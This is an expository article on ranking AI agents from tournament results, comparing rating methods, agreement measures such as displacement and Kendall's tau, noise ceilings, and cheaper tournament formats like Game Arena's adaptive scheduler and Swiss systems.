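Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings, because the copies share the original's weight in the mixture. In the earlier cycle, where the totals were 1,350, 950 and 700, the equilibrium mixture is about 18% A, 9% B and 73% C. Each agent scores exactly 50% against this mixture, so Nash averaging ranks all three equally.

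In the running example, agent #1 beats everyone, so the equilibrium is #1 alone, and every other agent's rating is its score against #1. This is a serious drawback because the ratings ignore 10 of the 15 matches. They also put #5 ahead of #4, because #5 won 35 games against #1 and #4 won 33, a difference that luck easily explains. If #1 left the pool, the ratings would depend entirely on results against #2. Agent #4 would then move back above #5, but #6 would also pass #5, by 36 wins to 35.

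Lanctot and colleagues raise the same objections in general terms, arguing that Nash averaging can discard most of the data and is very sensitive to which agents take part. When used on several tasks, it also needs scores that are comparable across them.

Alpha-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a process that repeatedly switches between agents. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's Alpha-Rank rating as the share of time the process spends on that agent in the long run. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the process keeps moving among the three agents, so each gets a share. In the running example, if switching strongly favours the winner, the process soon reaches #1 and almost never leaves. The ratings then identify the best agent but give little information about the order of the other five.

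### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues suggest using voting methods, with each task or game as a voter and the agents as candidates. Many of these methods check for a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. Agent #1 is the Condorcet winner in the running example.

Total scores don't always put a Condorcet winner first, as the earlier comparison of games won and matches won showed. Elo has the same weakness. In an example from the paper with three agents and five events, Elo gives the Condorcet winner the same rating as an agent it beat by three events to two.

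The paper compares voting methods by whether they always rank a Condorcet winner first, are unaffected by copies, and are consistent when voters are combined. Consistency means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group does too.

| Method | How it ranks | Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by copies | Consistent when combined | Work for m agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
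| Borda | by total pairwise wins | no | no | yes | m |
| Copeland | by matches won | yes | no | no | m² |
| Ranked pairs | accepts the most decisive matches first and skips any that would complete a cycle | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Kemeny | by the order that contradicts the fewest votes | yes | no | no | m! |
| Maximal lotteries | by a mixture that no other mixture beats | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |

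In the running example, ranked pairs, Copeland and Kemeny all give the tournament's order, and the eleven copies of #6 don't change how they rank the original agents. In other tournaments, copies can change Copeland's ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have one match win. Adding a copy of C gives B a second win and puts B in the lead.

A method that always returns a definite winner cannot have both the Condorcet property and consistency across groups. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by returning probabilities. For a win matrix, finding a maximal lottery means solving the same kind of game as in Nash averaging, but Lanctot and colleagues turn the solution into a ranking differently. They put the agents in the winning mixture first, remove them, and repeat the calculation with the rest.

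This method uses more of the data than comparing every agent only with the top-ranked one. It places each of the six agents in its own group, in the tournament's order, but places a rock-paper-scissors trio in a single tied group. The output doesn't show how far apart successive groups are, so readers also need the win matrix.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny's method quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, because m agents have m! possible orders. Six agents have only 720, which a computer can check instantly, but 20 have more than two quintillion. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation. Each agent gets a rating, and each recorded comparison adds a penalty that is close to 1 if the ratings contradict it and close to 0 if they agree with it. The penalty changes smoothly between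 these values, so a program can reduce the total by making small changes to the ratings.

The researchers prove that the ratings with the lowest total penalty put a Condorcet winner at the top if there is one. They then tested the method in three settings:

- On 865 sets of votes with at most ten candidates, its rankings were close to Kemeny's. Averaged within groups of similar size, they disagreed on between 0% and 4.3% of pairs.
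- In simulated contests among 20 agents, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met.
- On 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, it ordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players wrongly in games held back for testing. Elo and Copeland both got 8.34 wrong, and guessing would get 10.5 wrong.

The Diplomacy result is a real but small improvement, on data where most of the 52,958 players never met each other. In a complete round robin, by contrast, every pair plays, and Kemeny's method can rank a small pool directly.

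The method also has technical drawbacks. The program may stop at ratings that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. It still ranked the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases with up to 500 candidates, but in 56% with more than 500. An alternative solver that can guarantee a nearly optimal answer became numerically unstable with five or more candidates. A version with a different penalty always converges, but it can rank another agent above the Condorcet winner. In all versions, the ratings only determine an order, so unlike Bradley-Terry strengths, they don't predict win rates.

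### Deviation ratings

Earlier methods that ignore copies worked only for two players with directly opposed interests. Deviation ratings, introduced by Marris and colleagues, work for any number of players and for games in which one player's gain isn't always another's loss. The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a random plan that assigns every player a choice, where no player could do better by committing to one fixed choice instead. A choice's deviation rating is the average change in a player's payoff from switching from the plan to that choice, which is never above zero in equilibrium. To select among the possible plans, the method minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the step for the rest.

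One demonstration of the method uses a biased version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose points if they choose the same move. Ranking the moves by average payoff puts rock first, but adding many strategies that mostly play paper moves scissors to first. The deviation ratings stay equal in both cases.

For an ordinary win matrix, deviation ratings are the same as Nash averages apart from a constant, so they would also judge the six agents only by their results against #1. They add something new in games with three or more players. Marris and colleagues apply them to scores from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, by imagining a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task that separates them. On the August 2024 data, GPT-4o tied for first with Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong at different tasks, such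 as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

The researchers consider the tie sensible, because any order among the four would depend on how much weight each task gets. But the tie limits the ranking's use as a reference. The six pairs among these top four models have no correct order, so an evaluator's answers on them can't be marked right or wrong.

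## Scoring another ranking against the reference

Four measures are commonly used to score a ranking against the reference, and which of two flawed rankings scores better sometimes depends on the measure.

### Four measures of agreement

For each agent, let d be its place in the evaluator's ranking minus its place in the reference ranking.

- Exact placements are the agents with d = 0. Dodge and colleagues call their number the "pigeonhole score".
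- Displacement is the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs. Dodge and colleagues call it margin ranking loss, and statisticians call it Spearman's footrule.
- Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)], which for six agents is 1 − (sum of d²)/35.
- Kendall's tau, as before, is the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely. For six agents, each pair in the wrong order lowers it by 2/15, or about 0.133.

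The table applies all four to some possible rankings of the six agents in the running example.

| Evaluator's order, best first | Exact placements | Displacement | Spearman | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 (correct) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 1 3 4 5 6 (two neighbours swapped) | 4 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 6 (best agent third) | 3 | 4 | 0.829 | 0.733 |
| 2 1 3 4 6 5 (two separate swaps) | 2 | 4 | 0.886 | 0.733 |
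| 3 2 1 4 5 6 (#1 and #3 exchanged) | 4 | 4 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| 2 3 4 5 6 1 (best agent last) | 0 | 10 | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| 4 5 6 1 2 3 (top and bottom halves exchanged) | 0 | 18 | −0.543 | −0.200 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 (reversed) | 0 | 18 | −1 | −1 |

Counting exact placements is the crudest measure. If an evaluator puts the best agent last but orders the others correctly, no agent is in the right place, because the others all move up by one, yet 10 of the 15 pairs are still in the right order. Displacement gives partial credit but can't distinguish very bad rankings from one another. Any order that puts the three strongest agents in the bottom three places has the maximum displacement of 18, even if the agents within each half are in the right order. Spearman's correlation squares the differences, so one large misplacement lowers it more than several small ones.

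Tau is the easiest to explain. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that it equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. A tau of 0.733 therefore means that 13 out of 15 pairs are ordered correctly.

Displacement and tau are closely related. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) cites a proof that displacement is at least the number of pairs in the wrong order and at most twice that number.

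Displacement is also always even when neither ranking contains ties, so an odd total means there is an arithmetic mistake. This is because the signed differences in rank add up to zero, and removing a minus sign changes the sum by an even number. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, recount how Noga Alon proved this at twelve, when his parents' guests were scoring their guesses about the Eurovision song contest.

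### What guessing scores

A random order puts one agent in its correct place on average, however many agents there are. Its total displacement averages (n² − 1)/3, which is 11.7 for six agents, with a standard deviation of 3.5. *The inversion statistic in derangements and in other permutations* (Pinsky, 2025) gives the average number of reversed pairs as n(n − 1)/4, which is half of all pairs, so tau averages zero. For six agents, the sum of squared rank differences averages 35 by the formula in UCLA's *Distribution of Spearman's Rho*, so Spearman's correlation also averages zero.

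A recurrence in Ekhad and Zeilberger's paper gives the number of orders at each displacement:

| Displacement | Orders out of 720 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 18 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 46 | 9.7% |
| 8 | 93 | 22.6% |

For a single evaluator, a displacement of 4 is therefore significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level, but a displacement of 6 is not.

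Many studies use a simpler test. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) describes showing people two models, with or without explanations of their decisions, and asking which will do better on new data. It adds that researchers could extend the task to ranking several models. Ranking gives a finer measure or, as Dodge and colleagues put it, "puts more marks on the ruler". If a guess has even odds of being right, it takes five correct choices in a row (a 3.1% chance) to be as strong evidence against luck as one ranking with a displacement of 4. A perfect ranking of six agents, which has a 1 in 720 chance of happening by luck, is stronger evidence than nine correct choices in a row.

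Scoring answers only as right or wrong also fails when a question is too hard or too easy. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) asked 86 people to predict an agent's next move on the same 9 by 4 board. Only 10, 3 and 3 people got the first three predictions right, and 80 got the fourth, which left little room to detect differences between groups given different explanations. The researchers then gave partial credit according to how highly the agent itself had rated the predicted square. This only partly solved the problem, because nearly everyone now scored well on the second and third predictions, and only the first produced a statistically significant difference.

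The 15 pairs in a ranking aren't independent, because misjudging one agent can put five of them in the wrong order. So a study with ten evaluators has ten observations, not 150.

### Swaps that cost the same but shouldn't

Swapping any two neighbours gives a displacement of 2 and lowers tau to 0.867. But in the running example, the stronger neighbour's share of games won ranges from 52.6% (#3 against #4) to 90.9% (#5 against #6). Both measures therefore penalise confusing two nearly equal agents as much as missing an obvious difference.

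Machine translation researchers have struggled for years to choose a measure of agreement. The annual WMT conference ranks translation-grading programs by how well their grades agree with human ratings. Thompson and colleagues recount that the organisers used Spearman's correlation until 2013, when they noted that it penalises all errors equally, whether the translation systems being compared are close in quality or far apart. They switched to Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, but a single very good or very bad system can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one extreme point raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is only 0.82. In 2021 the organisers moved to the share of correctly ordered pairs, which again penalises all errors equally.

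One remedy is to keep counting pairs but give them different weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii define a version of Kendall's measure in which each pair in the wrong order costs an amount that depends on how different the two items are. Dividing by the sum of all the weights puts it on the same scale as tau:

weighted tau = 1 − 2 × (weight of the pairs in the wrong order) / (weight of all pairs)

A random ranking still averages zero, because it reverses each pair half the time. A pair's weight could be the gap between the two agents' total scores, or the margin in their own match (the winner's score minus 50%). The table shows the weighted score for each swap of neighbours in the running example.

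| Neighbours swapped | Plain tau | Weighted by gap in total score | Weighted by match margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 and #2 | 0.867 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
| #2 and #3 | 0.867 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| #3 and #4 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.990 |
| #4 and #5 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| #5 and #6 | 0.867 | 0.929 | 0.837 |

The choice of weight changes which swap is worst. With total scores it is #2 with #3, and with match margins it is #5 with #6. Total scores fit better when the reference ranking is based on them, because the weight is then the number of wins against this pool that someone would lose by picking the weaker agent. Match margins make more sense if the evaluators watched the two agents play each other. A researcher should choose the weight before seeing any evaluator's ranking.

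Errors near the top may also deserve more weight, because people usually want to use one of the best agents. Kumar and Vassilvitskii allow for this by weighting positions separately. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of the true top k agents that are missing from the evaluator's top k. If an evaluator picks the right top three agents but puts the best one third, its error is 100% for k = 1 and zero for k = 3.

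### Unsettled pairs and ties

If the tournament hasn't established which of two agents is stronger, the researcher has no correct answer to score against and can leave that pair out. In the running example, ranking by total score keeps all 15 pairs, while ranking by matches won drops #3 against #4 and leaves 14. The researcher should decide which pairs to leave out using only the tournament results, and should score every evaluator on the same pairs.

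The drawback of a cut-off is that a pair just above it counts fully while a pair just below it is ignored. Thompson and colleagues propose a gradual version called soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024. Each pair gets one p-value from the reference and another from the evaluator. A p-value is close to 0 if the evidence clearly favours the first system, close to 1 if it clearly favours the second, and 0.5 if it favours neither. The credit for the pair is one minus the difference between the two p-values.

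Suppose the reference p-value is 0.4, a slight lean towards the first agent. An evaluator who is certain the first agent is stronger scores 0.6, one who is certain the second is stronger scores 0.4, and one who can't tell scores 0.9. On six sets of translation data, using this measure instead of plain accuracy gave 31% more statistically significant differences between grading programs. Calculating it requires the evaluator's confidence, which an AI judge that scores hundreds of games can supply. A person who submits a single ranking can't supply it unless the study also asks how confident they are.

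Another option is to let the rankings contain ties and use a version of Kendall's measure called tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + R)(C + D + E)]

Here C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D the number in opposite orders, R the number tied only in the reference, and E the number tied only in the evaluator's ranking. Suppose the reference treats #3 and #4 as tied. An evaluator who lists all six agents in the tournament's order scores 14/√(15 × 14), or 0.966, and so does one who swaps #3 and #4. Only an evaluator who also ties them can score 1.

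But tau-b gives little credit for getting ties right. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which four of six items are tied in the reference. A ranking that reproduces all the ties but reverses one other pair has a tau-b of 0.78, while one that breaks all six tied pairs but orders the rest correctly has 0.77. They therefore recommend using the share of correct pairs, counting a matching tie as correct, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

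Hedging also raises the expected score under tau-b. If the reference has no ties and an evaluator can't separate #3 from #4, guessing yields 1 or 0.867, an average of 0.933, while declaring a tie yields 0.966. If an evaluator ties every agent, the formula divides by zero. Deutsch and colleagues found that WMT left such cases out of its averages, so a grading program could raise its average by tying every score in difficult cases. Researchers who allow ties should decide in advance how to score an evaluator that ties every agent.

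### The ceiling set by noise

An evaluator who knew every agent's exact strength would still disagree with a reference ranking based on too few games. Researchers can estimate how much agreement is possible in three steps:

1. Split the games into random halves, as before, and correlate the agents' scores in one half with their scores in the other. Call the result r.
2. Each half has only half the games, so correct for that with the Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r). R is the reliability of the whole tournament.
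3. Apply the attenuation formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) states as: observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The highest correlation to expect from an evaluator with no noise of its own is therefore √R. If the evaluator is noisy too, the maximum is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's ratings of images, accounts for the evaluator's noise by measuring how closely the predictions of separately trained copies of a network agree.

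In the running example the ceiling is practically 1, because almost any random half of the games gives the same order. The ceiling can be much lower, as in the Splendor tournament described earlier, where the two halves agreed with a tau of only 0.176. If the agents' scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between the halves and a reliability of 0.43 for the full tournament. The ceiling is then about 0.65, or 0.45 in terms of tau, so an evaluator with a tau of 0.4 on Splendor might be nearly perfect.

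The ceiling is higher than the split-half correlation, though the two are easily confused. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) had a language model predict how residents of the Baltimore area would answer 22 new survey questions, then ranked the questions by how much the answers differed between various groups. For the difference between employed and unemployed people, two halves of the real sample correlated at 0.55, which the paper treats as the upper limit. The model's ranking reached 0.57, which is possible because the full sample is more reliable than either half. By the formulas above, the ceiling is roughly 0.84, so the model still had considerable room to improve.

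The formulas need many agents and a reasonably precise r. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges, the human ratings had a split-half correlation of only 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of about 0.30. The paper warns that this figure depends on assumptions, and the interval for the split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087. If an AI judge's correlation with those ratings were 0.20, dividing it by the ceiling to estimate the correlation without noise would give anything from 0.5 to 1.4, although a correlation can't exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small. If the data don't allow that, researchers should report that they declined to correct it.

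A high ceiling doesn't prove that the reference is right, because splitting the games can't reveal an error that affects both halves, such as a first-move advantage that always goes to the same agent.

### A win-counter as the yardstick

Evaluators usually see far fewer games than the tournament contains, so even a sensible evaluator will sometimes see the weaker agent win and can't be expected to score perfectly. Random guessing, though, is too easy to beat. It is fairer to compare evaluators with a simple program that sees the same games, ignores the moves and explanations, and ranks the agents by how often they won.

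When two of the six agents are drawn at random and play one game, the winner is the stronger agent 84% of the time. An evaluator who picks the stronger agent 75% of the time does better than guessing, but would do better by naming the winner of the game.

The same applies to full rankings. Suppose the win-counter is given one game from each of the 15 pairs and breaks ties at random. Given the win rates in the running example, its tau will average about 0.74, roughly the score for putting the best agent third. An evaluator who watches those 15 games and also scores 0.74 may have understood the play well, but the score is not evidence of that.

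If evaluators regularly beat the win-counter, they must be getting useful information from the moves or the explanations. If they regularly do worse, something they saw is misleading them or they are forgetting results. Telling whether either is true requires more than one evaluator, and each should be compared with a win-counter that saw the same games, so that a lucky or unlucky set of games affects both.

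Counting wins is unfair when evaluators choose which games to watch, because some agents will have faced harder opponents in those games. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a small virtual draw for each pair adjusts for the difference in opponents. Any agent that the evaluator never saw has to go in the middle of the ranking.

Other papers use similar baselines. Lanctot and colleagues tested several methods, the simplest of which sorts agents by their average score so far. Bafna and colleagues compared their language model with two statistical predictions based on the previous year's survey. The model's ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real order, much higher than the baselines' 0.22 and 0.19.

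### Explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues designed their ranking task to measure explanation resolution, the smallest difference in strength between two agents that an explanation lets people detect. They borrowed the term from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can see two points as separate. People may need a good explanation to tell two expert agents apart, and some pairs may be too close in strength for any explanation to help.

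To measure an explanation's resolution, Dodge and colleagues propose giving different explanations to different groups, asking everyone to rank the same agents, and comparing the groups' average displacement. A lower average means a higher resolution. They illustrated the calculation with their own ten participants, grouped by the explanations each had chosen to use most, and got averages from 3.5 to 6. They present these figures only as a demonstration, because the 6 came from one person and people who choose different explanations may differ in other ways.

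*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020) made this kind of comparison using systems that answer questions about pictures. It tracked how the correlation between people's rankings of AI agents and the true ranking changed as people saw more examples. The correlation rose faster in the groups that saw explanations. The difference was statistically significant for one of the two systems (p < 0.001) but not for the other (p = 0.07).

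Average displacement can show which of two explanations works better on a given pool, but it isn't a resolution in the microscope's sense because it doesn't measure how small a difference people can detect. The same explanation would also score worse on a pool of closely matched agents. To get closer to the definition, researchers could plot the share of participants who ordered each pair of agents correctly against the pair's gap in strength. The resolution is then the gap at which the share reaches some fixed level, such as 75%. Mutant agents suit this design because researchers can produce many small gaps by varying the noise. Running the win-counter on the same games would give a second curve, and an explanation is useful where people's accuracy lies above that curve.

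## Testing cheaper tournaments against a full round robin

A full round robin between language models soon becomes very expensive as the pool grows. Plomecka and colleagues calculate that, for 39 models and ten games, playing every scheduled match on Game Arena to its maximum length would have cost $3.81 million. The matches actually cost $1.44 million because the platform's scheduler stopped lopsided ones early.

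Researchers test whether a shortcut like this preserves the ranking by replaying a complete tournament with some games left out, or by simulating agents whose true order they chose.

### How Game Arena's scheduler works

The scheduler starts with a target number of games for each pair in each seating order. In chess, the target is 20 games with each colour. About every four minutes, the scheduler goes through these steps:

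1. Fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the finished games.
2. For each pair, divide the difference in strength by its standard error and convert the result into a confidence, q, that the order is right. No difference gives a q of 0.5, and a difference of 1.64 standard errors gives 0.95.
3. If q is above 0.95, reduce the pair's target.
4. Request enough games to reach the new target, counting any that are still running.

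The formula for the reduced target, rounded down to a whole number, is

new target = (1 − x³) × old target, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05

If the target is 100 games and q is 0.98, then x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so the new target is 78. If the scheduler has already requested 60 games, it requests 18 more, and if it has requested 78 or more, it requests none. Cubing x keeps the first cuts small. A q of 0.96 removes only one game from the target, while a q of 0.99 removes 52. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again and the match resumes.

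The confidence also depends on games against other opponents, so it describes the order of two agents' overall strengths, not who would win their match. In the running example, the scheduler would soon calculate a high confidence that #3 ranks above #4, although 1,000 games between them aren't enough to show which one wins more often.

Plomecka and colleagues treat q as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. For two equally strong agents, q would exceed 0.95 in about one check out of ten, and repeated checks make a match more likely to end early by chance.

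### Replaying a complete chess tournament

Finishing every match on Game Arena would have cost another $2.37 million. Plomecka and colleagues instead used an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 40 games per pair, 6,120 games in total. Each time the scheduler chose a pair, it received that pair's next two recorded games, one with each colour. The researchers repeated this 200 times, shuffling the recorded games, and compared the results with those from spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs.

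| Measure | Scheduler | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Games used, out of 6,120 | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Kendall's tau with the full tournament | 0.978 | 0.9585 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 153 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Correct order among the six closest pairs | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Replays with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |

Spreading games evenly took about 3,670 games to reach the scheduler's tau. The scheduler used about 60% fewer games than this even schedule and 76% fewer than the full tournament.

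However, its ratings were slightly further from those of the full tournament, with a typical error of 36 Elo points against 34 for the even spread. It also put the runner-up first in 77.5% of replays, compared with 47% for the even spread. The top two models were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with a margin of error of more than 60, so neither order is clearly wrong.

The replay probably overstates how closely the scheduler's ranking would match one from a new tournament, because the reference ranking includes the games the scheduler used. The six closest matches ran to the full 40 games, so for those pairs the scheduler used the same results as the reference, including any luck. A stricter test would compute the reference ranking from half of each match's games and give the scheduler only the other half.

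### Simulations with known strengths

In a simulation, researchers can assign each agent a true strength, generate random game results from those strengths, and see how well a tournament recovers the order. Plomecka and colleagues did this with 10 to 50 models whose strengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 220 Elo points. The full round robin had 40 games per pair.

| Models | Games, full | Games, scheduler | Tau with true order, full | Tau with true order, scheduler |
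|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 691 | 0.943 | 0.924 |
| 20 | 7,600 | 2,391 | 0.959 | 0.940 |
| 30 | 17,400 | 4,969 | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| 40 | 31,200 | 7,820 | 0.971 | 0.954 |
| 50 | 49,000 | 11,625 | 0.973 | 0.953 |

With 50 models, even the full round robin put about 17 of the 1,225 pairs in the wrong order. The scheduler misordered about 29 but used less than a quarter of the games. It saved a larger share of games in larger pools, because any two models had more opponents in common.

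With 20 models, the tau between the scheduler's ranking and the full round robin's was 0.925, lower than either ranking's tau with the true order. The two tournaments made different mistakes, so comparing their rankings counts both sets of mistakes. When a shortcut ranks some pairs differently from a round robin, it may therefore be right about some of them.

These simulations generate results from the Bradley-Terry model, which the scheduler also assumes. The researchers tried wider and narrower gaps in strength, as well as a first-player advantage combined with draws, and the savings stayed between about 70% and 77%. But every version gave each model a single strength, so none could produce an agent like #3 in the running example, which did better against #5 than against the weaker #6.

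A shortcut can reverse the ranking when agents form a cycle like the earlier one, in which A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 60% against C, and C wins 55% against A. With equal numbers of games, the Bradley-Terry order is A, C, B. If a shortcut played 40 games in each of the two closer matches but only four between A and B, the expected results would give the order B, C, A. With only three agents, Game Arena's scheduler would not stop the match between A and B so early, but simulations without such cycles can't show how often it makes smaller errors of this kind.

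### What the scheduler saved

On the live platform, the scheduler used 147,015 games instead of 384,200, a reduction of 61.7%. The reduction ranged from 50.5% in bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row. Models within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of the maximum number of games, while those at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. Adding 16 new models cost $639,000 instead of $1.81 million.

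These percentages depend on the maximum the organisers chose, because a higher maximum would produce a larger saving even if the scheduler played the same games. The total also includes the two team games, where the fourfold counting described earlier made the scheduler stop too soon. If every match in those games had run to the maximum, the overall saving would have been 53.3%.

Plomecka and colleagues describe the formula, like the targets, as a rule of thumb. The scheduler works on each game separately, so it can't move money from a game with a settled ranking to one that needs more evidence. They have checked only in chess whether the scheduler agrees with a full round robin of real games. Poker would be a valuable second test because it involves more luck and accounts for most of the cost.

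### Active evaluation

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* treats scheduling as part of a more general problem. In each round, a method picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and produces a new ranking of all the agents. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over all rounds, so reaching a good ranking early lowers a method's average error. Their error measure combines the top-k error described earlier with the share of pairs among the true top k that the method orders wrongly. If k equals the number of agents, only the second part counts.

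They first tested the methods on simulated data with eight agents and 50 tasks. They chose a true order of the agents, then drew each task's own order from the Mallows model, in which each pair of agents reversed from the true order multiplies the probability by a fixed number. If that number is 0.3, a particular order with one reversed pair is 30% as likely as the true order, and one with two reversed pairs is 9% as likely.

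When they scored the whole ranking at this setting of the simulation, the simplest method did best. It picked tasks and agents at random and sorted the agents by average score, with an average error of 0.002 over 10,000 rounds. On published results for eight agents on 57 Atari video games, the same method had an error of 0.260, the worst of the 16 methods tested. Elo ratings fitted to all the results so far did well in both cases, with errors of 0.006 in the simulation and 0.011 on the Atari data.

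Nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used the order that disagrees least with the 57 separate game rankings. Sorting by average score may produce a different order however much data it gets. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which had the lowest error at 0.008, minimises a smoothed version of nearly the same disagreement. The comparison therefore partly measures how closely each method's goal matches the chosen definition of ground truth. Most of the methods also picked agents at random, so the results are more informative about ranking methods than about scheduling.

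### Knockout and Swiss tournaments

Older ways of reducing the number of games use a fixed format. A knockout eliminates the loser of each match. A Swiss tournament keeps every agent in and, in each round, pairs agents that have similar scores and haven't met before. With 32 agents and one game per match, a round robin takes 496 games, a Swiss tournament takes 16 per round, and a knockout takes 80 in total if the losers play on for the lower places.

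The result of a knockout depends heavily on who meets whom. In a knockout between the four strongest agents in the running example, with one game per match, agent #1 would win the tournament 74% of the time if it met #4 first, 65% if it met #2 first and 62% if it met #3 first.

Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated these formats with 32 players and six sets of win probabilities, running each combination a million times. A five-round Swiss tournament takes 80 games, the same as the knockout. It put fewer pairs in the wrong order than the knockout in 56% of comparisons when the players had the ratings of real chess players, and in 94% when the gaps in skill were largest. Playing three games in every knockout match tripled the number of games but reduced the number of wrong pairs by less than 8%. Knockouts did about as well as Swiss tournaments at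 finding the best player, but a reference ranking must also put the other players in the right order.

Using prior ratings to keep strong players apart early improved the results by up to 10% when the ratings were perfect, but by at most 3% when they were as inaccurate as real chess ratings. All six sets of probabilities rule out draws and cycles, so the results may not hold for agents like those in the running example.

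The accuracy of a Swiss tournament also depends on how it pairs players with similar scores. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021) simulated seven rounds with 32 players. The Burstein pairing system recovered the true order better than the more widely known Dutch system, and the Monrad system did by far the worst.

Adding rounds makes a ranking more accurate, but each extra round helps less. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) simulated chess tournaments in which one team was 100 Elo points stronger than 15 equal rivals. When the favourite's chance of finishing first was raised from 67% to 71%, the chance that the winner was certain before the last round also rose, from 3.3% to 5.6%. That is a drawback for spectators, but a researcher who only wants an accurate ranking can ignore it and keep adding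 rounds until every pair has met.

Organisers already use the Swiss format to rank AI agents. AIcrowd's *Final Tournament Format, Scoring and Tie-Breaks* describes a chess contest with 40 games per match. With 32 agents, five Swiss rounds would take 3,200 games, compared with 19,840 for a full round robin. If the number of agents is odd, one sits out each round and receives half a match point according to one part of the published rules, or a full point according to another. With so few rounds, that half-point difference could move an agent several places.

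*ArenaRL* reports a less favourable result for the Swiss format. It used each format to rank eight attempts at a task during training, then measured how often the trained model's travel plans beat a fixed set of plans. The win rate was 32.9% with a full round robin and 28.3% with a Swiss tournament. A knockout reached 32.5% with 14 comparisons instead of 28. The first half of those comparisons were used to seed the bracket so that the strongest attempts were kept apart. But the test had only 250 tasks, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. Training success is also an indirect measure of ranking accuracy, and the knockout beat the full round robin on two of the five types of task.

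### Robot football

Researchers can also test formats with real agents whose strengths they didn't choose. RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, has a league in which programs play simulated football. In *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran one round robin for the top eight teams of 2012 and another for the top eight of 2013, with about 1,000 games per pair, or 28,000 for each year. The official rankings had come from only 20 games in 2012 and 16 in 2013. Each official ranking had a displacement of 12 from that year's round-robin ranking, compared with an average of 21 for a random order of eight teams.

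The researchers proposed playing each pair once and then holding four playoffs, between first and second, third and fourth, and so on. They estimated that this format would have reduced the displacement to 4 in 2012 and 6 in 2013. However, some pairs of teams had not met in the real competitions, so they filled in 10 of the 28 results for 2012 and 13 for 2013 with averages from the large round robin, which made agreement with it more likely.

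Their second test avoids this problem. They built 10,000 random tournaments for each format by drawing results from the recorded games. The new format came closest to the reference ranking, followed by the 2012 format and then the 2013 format. But the formats with more games also did better (32, 20 and 16 games, respectively), so the new format may have come closest only because it was longer. According to a follow-up paper, also called *Simulation leagues* (2014), RoboCup adopted the proposal that year.

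Drawing from recorded games preserves any cycles and unusual match-ups among the real teams, which a simulation with one strength per team would leave out. This method still measures agreement with the large round robin, whose order depends on the scoring rule. For 2013, Budden and colleagues scored the large round robin first by average points per game, and then by rounding each pair's average score to whole goals and awarding points for that result. Switching from the first method to the second swapped third and fourth place and reduced the official ranking's displacement from 12 to 10.

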